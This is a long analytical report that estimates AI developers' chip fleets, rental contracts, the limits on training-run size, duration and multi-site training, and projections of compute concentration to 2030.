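DeepMind and Meta have the widest intervals because nobody outside the two companies knows how they divide their chips. For Google, Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100e owned and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. DeepMind's models use some of that half, because Cloud sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's main model family, to businesses. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind's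 work takes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, and 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million H100e.

DeepMind's share of Google's compute is less certain than the size of Google's fleet. The share could be from 32% to 67%, a factor of 2.1, while the interval for fleet size spans a factor of 1.4. The outside evidence on the share is also inconsistent. SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone, which would leave little compute for Google's other internal uses once Gemini's consumer services are included.

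The calculation for Meta has the same form. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running, and the laboratory's share of those was between 33% and 81%. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements. But it then spent heavily on recruiting researchers for the new laboratory and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI guesses from this that the laboratory's share was about half, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy".

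A bound on what Google or Meta could train depends less on the current split of their chips between uses, because management can change it. Meta had few if any outside customers for its chips in 2025, so it could have moved all 1.72 million running H100e, 70% more than its laboratory's estimated compute, to one purpose if it accepted the loss of advertising revenue. Google could have moved the 1.7 million running H100e it used internally, half of its total, and the roughly 600,000 that ran Gemini for business customers. Together these make about 2.3 million H100e, without taking back capacity that Google had rented out.

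### Which chips to divide by

OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether the total includes chips that have been paid for but are not yet running. Nobody publishes how many chips are running, so Epoch AI uses the number sold one or two quarters earlier as an approximation.

| World total at the end of 2025 | H100e | OpenAI's share | Share across OpenAI's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
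| All chips sold | 20 million | 9% | 6–11% |
| Chips running, with a one-quarter lag | 16 million | 11% | 8–14% |
| Chips running, with a two-quarter lag | 12 million | 15% | 10–18% |

The 9% figure is a poor comparison because OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were all running, while the 20 million included chips in warehouses and on trucks. Choosing between a delay of one quarter and two is harder. Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, before any cloud company receives them, so CoreWeave's installation time covers only the last part of the delay. Faults also hold up many buyers at once, as when racks of GB200s overheated in early 2025 and customers waited months to use machines they had already received.

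Assuming a single typical lag can also give a wrong estimate when sales are growing quickly. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest are used immediately. If the stock of chips sold tripled over that year to 20 million H100e, a uniform one-year lag would put the number running at 6.7 million. The correct figure would be about 11 million, because a third of the new chips would already be in use.

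The five developers' central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips running if the lag is one quarter. A longer lag that reduced the chips running to 12 million would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, so dividing 6.1 million by 12 million, which gives about half, would overstate the developers' share.

As sales grow, the number of chips sold but not yet running increases each year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If those chips take a quarter to install, the TPUs alone that are waiting to be installed represent more compute than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

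### Chips that partners run

A developer that rents a chip can normally choose what runs on it. In its S-1, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that it can move most of its capacity between serving customers and training. The exception is the inference that cloud companies run to sell access to a developer's models through their own platforms.

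Epoch AI counts the compute that cloud providers use to serve a developer's models in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's, following each company's accounting. Microsoft pays for the chips on which it serves OpenAI's models, and since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives any of the revenue from that service. These chips may equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and Epoch AI gives half as an upper bound. They belong in a bound on Microsoft's compute because Microsoft can assign them to other work.

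Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates the number of these chips from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid the three companies in 2025 as their share of sales. If their share was 20–40%, the sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from inference. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research, so the three companies' platforms used only about 10% of its total compute, or 120,000 H100e. Anthropic may be unable to reassign these chips, so an estimate of the compute it could redirect within a week should exclude them, though an upper bound should still include them.

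### Whether a supplier can take chips back

Before 2026, analysts knew little about the terms on which developers rent compute. Anthropic's S-1 describes its main contracts, and Tom's Hardware lists the conditions under which Anthropic can leave each one. The largest with a current supplier are these:

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | about $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
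| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

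Most of this spending is a fixed commitment. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By November the total had risen to about $900 billion.

The table covers only Anthropic's right to end each contract, but a bound on what Anthropic can train depends on whether the supplier can end it. Among the contracts that Tom's Hardware describes, the supplier has a stated right to leave in only two. SpaceX can leave on the same 90 days' notice as Anthropic, and the cloud company Lambda can cancel most of its contract if it fails to secure a lease on a building. Long fixed terms make the other suppliers unlikely to withdraw, but a customer's minimum payment does not in itself guarantee supply.

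Anthropic is also moving closer to owning its compute. Under the Broadcom contracts it leases the chips themselves, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that it plans to put leased chips in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. A cloud company that only houses someone else's chips cannot rent them to another customer, so as this arrangement spreads, used compute will become a better guide to what Anthropic controls.

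### How fast control moved at Colossus

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows how quickly control of a large fleet can change. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that announcement with the companies' later filings. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips, with 230,000 in Colossus 1 and about 95,000 in Colossus 2. If the chips in Colossus 2 are Blackwells, Anthropic's share came to about 520,000 H100e, which left SpaceXAI with just under 900,000 of the two campuses' 1.4 million H100e. The deal added over 40% to the fleet Anthropic had in December 2025, and according to SpaceX's prospectus, the capacity would ramp up over only two months, May and June.

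Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, he wanted to be able to reclaim the chips if SpaceX's own needs grew. SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

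The terms then changed in Anthropic's favour. Under the terms in the June prospectus, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so SpaceX could have recovered all the chips by early November. Under the agreements in Anthropic's S-1, neither side can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so SpaceX cannot recover the first group of chips before April 2027 or the second before about the end of May. An analyst using the June terms in October would have overestimated how many chips SpaceX could redirect within four months and underestimated how long Anthropic could count on them.

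The deal has also grown, and Anthropic's payments will rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The S-1 does not give the number of chips, but if the price per H100e has stayed the same, Anthropic's share will be about 1.3 million H100e. Google is also renting 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would give the two campuses 2.1 million. On these assumptions, SpaceX's own laboratory would have about half a million of the 2.1 million H100e that SpaceX would own.

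SpaceX has strong reasons not to use its exit clause. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX might also be unable to make full use of any chips it took back. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. A forecast of what SpaceX will train should account for both points. An upper bound should still include the rented chips from the date SpaceX can recover them, since a company that badly wanted a larger run could accept the loss of revenue.

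A bound on Anthropic's compute has to allow for further deals of this kind, which Anthropic could afford. Google's contract with SpaceX works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three times the 2025 rents. Even at that price, a million H100e would cost about $10 billion for 90 days, and Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Finding an owner with that many chips to spare would be harder, because other customers have already reserved much of the world's capacity under long contracts. A ceiling for the next six months should therefore include the largest block of chips that another owner could plausibly free and rent out in that time. In the two months after May 2026, that block was about half a million H100e.

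## How much of a fleet one training run can take

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100e, could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if every chip had worked on one model. Actual runs have been much smaller. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* called xAI's Grok 4 the largest training run to date, and its figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers use most of their chips for other work and usually stop a run within months. Chips that share a run also spend part of their time waiting for one another.

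### Serving, experiments and the final run

The most detailed breakdown of a developer's compute covers OpenAI in 2024. Documents that OpenAI gave investors that September put its spending for the year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and arrived at a total of about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) compute. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute.

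GPT-4.5 made up most of that sum. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

A bound should be based on the share of the fleet that a run occupies while it lasts, whereas the 9.6% is a share of a year's spending. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 385,000 a year later, so it probably had around 200,000 in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was training. The run therefore took between a fifth and a half of the fleet.

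Newer figures cover four companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The table combines several Epoch AI analyses, including a breakdown of company spending, with estimates that Tom's Hardware made from Anthropic's S-1.

| Developer and period | Serving customers | R&D | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
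| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 34% | at least 66% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | 95% | 12.3% |

(The last column covers twelve months for each of the two Chinese companies, and Anthropic's R&D share for 2026 includes its own internal use of Claude.)

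Research may have taken somewhat more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. According to leaked accounts described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, the company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D, and its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, probably mostly for inference. If both sums bought only compute, research took 59%. But together they exceed the $16.3 billion cloud bill reported elsewhere, so either they include other costs or the reported bill is too low.

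All these percentages are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. As Epoch AI points out, R&D work may therefore perform fewer operations per dollar, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

An actor could change this split for a larger run, but taking chips from customers is expensive. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers, so each dollar of compute it moved to training would have cost it about seven dollars of revenue on average. It also says customers want more compute than it has. Taking chips from experiments costs no immediate revenue, but developers use experiments to learn which methods will work at full scale, and skipping them would risk wasting the final run.

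A company that copies methods others have already tested needs fewer experiments. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this explanation, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Epoch AI estimates at $5 million to $51 million. The evidence on companies that copy is therefore weak, but an upper bound should still allow for an actor that already has a tested method and can put its whole research allocation into one run. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, such a run would have used about half the fleet.

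### How long a run should last

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that this stops being worthwhile beyond a certain length, because a rival that starts later can buy more and better chips and still finish first.

Suppose a developer must finish by a deadline *T* and can choose its starting time *S*. The computing power it can buy grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, from *C* at time zero. If the developer keeps the same chips throughout, the run performs

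compute = *C* × e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*).

Waiting raises the second factor and lowers the third. The derivative with respect to *S* is *C* × e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1], which is zero when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best run length is 1/*g* years. Each day of delay makes the chips faster by a fixed percentage but shortens the run by one day. One day is a small share of a very long run, so starting later increases total compute, but in a short run the lost day removes more compute than the faster chips add.

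Sevilla and colleagues put *g* at 1.31, which means the compute going into large runs doubled every 6.3 months. The best length is then 1/1.31 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. If only the price-performance of chips improved, and budgets stayed the same, *g* would be 0.281 and the best length 3.6 years. Counting better algorithms as well as better chips and growing budgets shortens the best length to 6.5 months.

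Missing the best length by a few months reduces a run's compute only slightly. With *g* at 1.31 and the same deadline, a six-month run performs 92% as many operations as a nine-month run, and a 100-day run performs 68%. In exchange for the lost compute, a developer that trains for 100 days can spend five more months on experiments before it has to commit to a design.

If the developer can add chips during the run, the best length returns to 3.6 years, because the developer can spend later money on a run already under way instead of waiting for a bigger budget. Improving algorithms are still a reason to start later, since the developer may have to fix its training method at the beginning. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version that accounts for both added chips and improving algorithms, which gives 10.2 months. A separate update by Epoch AI, which uses newer growth rates and leaves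 out budgets, puts the limit at 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. It also finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, training time would reach the limit around May 2027.

A ceiling on FLOP alone should ignore better algorithms, which make an old run less useful but do not reduce the number of operations it performs. If an actor's fleet has been growing exponentially at a rate *g*, all the chip-time it has ever supplied equals its present size multiplied by 1/*g*. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled each year, so *g* was about 1.39 per year and 1/*g* about 8.7 months. By December 2025, even a run that had begun years earlier and used every chip as it arrived could have done no more work than that month's fleet could do in 8.7 months, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation.

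Both arguments assume that the fleet is growing. If an agreement or a shortage froze an actor's fleet, *g* would fall to zero and each extra month of training would add as much compute as the last. To stop very large runs, a limit on the number of chips therefore needs a separate limit on training time or run size.

Developers do not appear to plan their runs as the argument assumes. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, compared the theory with 95 past runs. On average, developers used chips that were 2.54 years out of date and got about half as much computing power per dollar as the best available chips would have given. Longer runs delivered more compute per dollar, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research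 group, said that hardware and software progress were too unpredictable to plan around.

Another objection in the post is that new chip models come out only every one to two years, so a developer who waits a few months usually gets no better chip. This matters most for the 3.6-year result. In the nine-month result, rising budgets account for about four-fifths of *g*, and a developer can spend a larger budget on existing chips. The longest run in the post's own data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest limit, then 5.4 months. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable ceiling for a commercial developer, but it rests more on past behaviour and competition than on any technical barrier.

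### How many chips can work together

A run adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of data, and each step normally can't start until the previous one finishes. Developers can give each chip a different part of the batch, a different group of the model's layers, or a different part of each calculation within a layer, and they usually combine these methods. The run for Falcon-180B, an earlier language model, split the data 64 ways, the layers eight ways and the calculations within layers eight ways, so it used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

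With more chips, each one gets a smaller piece of work and spends a larger share of its time moving data. Multiplying two *d* × *d* matrices takes about 2*d*³ operations but only 3*d*² reads and writes to memory. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. If the pieces become small enough, the chip waits for its memory, and utilisation falls. Traffic between chips causes similar delays.

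Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses a model built by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph. It finds that, with the hardware and methods of 2024, a three-month run could grow to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before utilisation dropped substantially. A developer could go beyond that by accepting lower utilisation.

A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum time a message takes to pass between chips. Suppose a model has 120 layers, the chips exchange results four times per layer in each step, and each exchange takes nine microseconds. A step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips there are. About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months, so at 4 million tokens per step the model could process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Under a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters. At six operations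 per parameter per token, the training would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The limit at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP depends on the batch size. A larger batch allows fewer steps and gives each chip more work between exchanges, but beyond the critical batch size, adding data to a step brings little further improvement. Epoch AI assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues found faster growth, and using their result moves the start of the decline to around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of 100, and the higher value is far beyond any present fleet.

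Faster chips do not by themselves raise the limit on the size of an efficient training run. Epoch AI found that the largest efficient run is smaller on H100s than on the older A100s, because arithmetic speed rose more than memory and network speed. In the newer Blackwell systems, a GB200 rack connects 72 chips with the fast links that usually joined only eight H100s, which keeps more traffic inside the rack. But each chip does 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100 with about the same bandwidth to the rest of the data centre.

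*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) presents a tool that calculates the limit for any set of specifications. Erdil and Besiroglu tried it on the GTX 580, a graphics card that researchers used to train a famous image model in 2012. In principle, 16 million of these cards could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months with little loss of efficiency, at a cost of about $5 billion. Nobody had that much money for AI in 2012, and budgets kept runs far below the limits of the hardware. This was still true in 2025, when OpenAI's entire fleet could perform only about a quarter of the lower estimate of the limit, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in 100 days.

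### Linking an owner's campuses

These calculations treat the chips as being in one place, but OpenAI's are spread over many sites. Its campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 240 megawatts in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates 864 H100e per megawatt for the site, which would give about 207,000 H100e, enough for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The bound was therefore about eight times higher if OpenAI could link all its sites than if it could use only Abilene.

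Epoch AI tested the idea on paper with a very large run. It imagined 23 data centres across the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power and 3.7 million GB200s between them, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Together they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. (The calculation uses the chips' 8-bit speed, so a 16-bit run would be half as large.)

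Each data centre would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch, and the sites would combine their results at the end of each step. Epoch AI assumed a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Exchanging updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters would take about 220 milliseconds in all, if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. This would lengthen the run by at most 5%, or five days. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

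The result depends on the large batch, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on much smaller runs. The largest batch for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange could add about 80% to the training time unless the chips kept calculating during it. Distant sites could still be linked, but a bound that assumes these smaller batches should use a lower utilisation.

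Some developers have already trained across sites. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has used several campuses for one model, and Nvidia tested a run between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says it is unclear how many sites DeepMind used for its first Gemini model or how far apart they were. The article also quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. SpaceX, however, reportedly struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other sites.

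Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and make the engineering harder. An upper bound should nevertheless count all campuses that already have fast connections. For sites without them, the time needed to get permits and lay fibre matters. An actor with a year to prepare could connect more of its fleet than one with a month. (Training on many small machines over the public internet is a different problem, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains.)

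Reinforcement learning makes it easier to spread a run over many sites. In this later phase of training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less fully than the earlier phases do. In its study of MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% utilisation for the earlier phases on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, the study gives 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another.

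More sites can take part, but each chip-hour yields fewer operations. If OpenAI gave half its chip-time to pretraining at 35% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, average utilisation would be 22.5%. The whole fleet would then perform about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, instead of the 5.2 × 10²⁷ it would perform at 35%.

### A worked example

The full calculation for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 has four steps:

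1. Multiply 1.74 million H100e by 989.5 trillion operations per second, the H100's dense 16-bit rate. The fleet's peak is 1.72 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
2. Multiply by 35% utilisation, which leaves 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. Multiply by 8.64 million seconds, or 100 days. The whole fleet performs 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
4. Multiply by the share of the fleet in the run. A quarter, which is within the range for GPT-4.5, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

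The next table starts from the quarter-fleet run and changes one input at a time. Run duration varies from two to nine months, the range assumed in Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030.

| Input | Low and high values | Run size (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet | 10% to 100% | 5.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| Duration | 60 to 270 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 |
| Utilisation | 15% to 50% | 5.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 |
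| Number format | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 |
| Size of the fleet | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e | 9.4 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 |

The share of the fleet assigned to a training run matters most in forecasting the run's compute. The chip count matters least, though it takes the most work to estimate. Knowing how many of its chips OpenAI planned to use for its next run, and for how long, would narrow a forecast of that run much more than better data on its total chip count, which would hardly narrow it.

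The order is different for an upper bound. A cautious analyst sets the share at 100%, which removes the largest uncertainty by assumption, and picks the longest run the situation allows. Utilisation, number format and fleet size remain, and together they leave a factor of about 12 between the lowest and highest results. Most of that comes from utilisation and number format, and an inspector could get evidence on both from a developer's training records.

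### Why actual runs are smaller

The whole-fleet figure of 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is about ten times the estimate for Grok 4. Part of the difference is that Grok 4's developer had a smaller fleet than OpenAI, and part is that Grok 4 was already out when Epoch AI wrote about it in October 2025. A fleet that quadruples every year doubles every six months, so comparing a finished model with its developer's latest chip count understates how large the run was relative to the chips available at the time.

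Most of the rest comes from how compute is allocated. If OpenAI divided its 2025 compute as the evidence suggests, half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill went to R&D and, as in 2024, 9.6% of that half went to final runs, or about $780 million. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, that would buy 490 million hours, enough for about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP across all the year's final runs at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. This total is close to Grok 4's training compute, although the estimate uses no data from xAI.

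Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid training the largest possible model. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a larger model costs more to serve. A long training run also delays release while competitors improve.

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that the company used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's fleet kept growing, which left more room for a large run later, and Epoch AI expected runs to start growing again. The half of its fleet that OpenAI gave to research at the end of 2025 could have completed a run five times the size of Grok 4 in 100 days, without new chips or any taken from customers.

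## Projecting the largest actor's compute to 2030

A bound on what an actor could train in 2028 or 2030 needs a forecast of its fleet. Forecasters usually split the fleet into two factors:

**developer's fleet = world stock of AI chips × developer's share of that stock**

Growth in a developer's compute is the growth in the world stock multiplied by the growth in the developer's share of it. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world stock roughly tripled, so OpenAI's share grew about 1.5-fold. Separating the two factors is useful because chip factories and total investment set the growth of the stock, while a developer's revenue, funding and contracts set its share. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so no developer's compute can grow faster than the world stock indefinitely.

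### The AI 2027 forecast

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) used this method for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expected the world stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Each year, chip makers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area, and each unit of area would compute 1.35 times as fast. He expected production to be limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, with no shortage of silicon wafers before 2028. He thought capacity for both memory and packaging could double every year, but lowered the growth rate to 1.65-fold because newer designs are harder to make.

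Dean also expected compute to concentrate, with the two or three largest developers each using 15–20% of the stock, or 15–20 million H100e, by the end of 2027. In his detailed projection, OpenAI's share rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20%, and the share used for Google's AI development reaches 16%. If the leading developer's share grows about 1.5-fold a year and the stock grows 2.25-fold, its compute grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold over three years.

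Later estimates allow a first check:

| Measure | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | just under 7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| Leading developer's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100e | about 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
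| Largest training run by mid-2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled out. Dean started from too high a stock and expected it to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled. Both figures include chips that were not yet running. His estimates for OpenAI hold up well, although he gives a 2025 compute bill of $12.5 billion in another table.

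Dean was less accurate about training runs. He assumed that the leading developer would spend 40% of its compute on them, and the largest run known by October 2025 was half the size he had expected by May. He had labelled that part of his forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". He also expected Google's share of owned chips to fall from 21% to 18% by 2027, but Epoch AI estimates it was about 25% at the end of 2025.

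### What 2026 sales and contracts imply

The world stock is probably still growing faster than Dean expected. Chip makers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, the stock will reach about 53 million by December, compared with Dean's projection of 40 million.

Nvidia's results support the higher figure. According to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article for German investors, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the third quarter of its financial year, more than half of what it earned in all of 2025. If 85% of that paid for chips and servers, Nvidia sold about 5.5 to 7 million H100e in three months, based on the Blackwell prices Epoch AI assumes. More expensive memory would lower this estimate, and newer chips would raise it.

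OpenAI's share is rising too, but perhaps more slowly than Dean expected. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the end of 2025 it was paying about $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, $50 billion buys an average of 4 GW over the year, or 3 GW if rents are 30% higher. Either average is consistent with growth from 1.9 GW to 5–7 GW by December, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5–6 GW. If the added chips are Blackwells, 5–6 GW would power 5.4 to 6.6 million H100e, or 10–12% of a stock of 53 million. Dean projected a 14% share for the leading developer over a period centred on late 2026.

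OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Twelve gigawatts would power around 15 million H100e, the bottom of Dean's range. But if spending on chips grows 70% in 2027 and each dollar buys 30% more computing power, the world stock may pass 120 million by then, and OpenAI would hold about 12% of it. Dean could be roughly right about the leader's fleet because his underestimate of the stock and overestimate of the share would offset each other.

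Anthropic may not be far behind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of its obligations, mostly for computing, fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. At $12–16 billion per gigawatt, $70.7 billion would pay for an average of 4.4 to 5.9 GW over those 12 months. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 7–8 GW by the end of 2027, according to a memo described in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*.

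Contracts are a good guide for a year or two, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Plans for later years are less reliable. The same memo puts OpenAI at 30 GW by 2030, and *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a lease for a single site five times the size of OpenAI's total 2025 capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI reached its 2029 target for American capacity years early, but 3 of those 10 GW were contracts signed in the previous 90 days. OpenAI has also turned down an expansion in Texas, paused a British project and dropped a Norwegian one. Tangermann cites reports that about half of the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation. A forecast should discount announced gigawatts for such failures, while an upper bound can count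 them in full from the earliest date a site could open.

### Running out of headroom

A developer can grow faster than the world stock only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI worked out in May 2026 how long this could last. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world stock triples. Their joint share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

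joint share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, which is impossible in practice because other companies also need chips. The limit comes sooner if more developers grow this quickly. The five largest held about 38% at the end of 2025, and at the same rates they would need the entire world stock within 3.4 years.

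Once the leading developers hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total stock. For their compute to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry would have to quadruple its output each year. Epoch AI notes that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective annually, so spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 9% of the present world economy. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this much only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

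Fleets would keep growing even in a slowdown. If the industry sold 33 million H100e in 2026 and in each year afterwards, a stock of 53 million would grow by 62% in 2027 and 38% in 2028.

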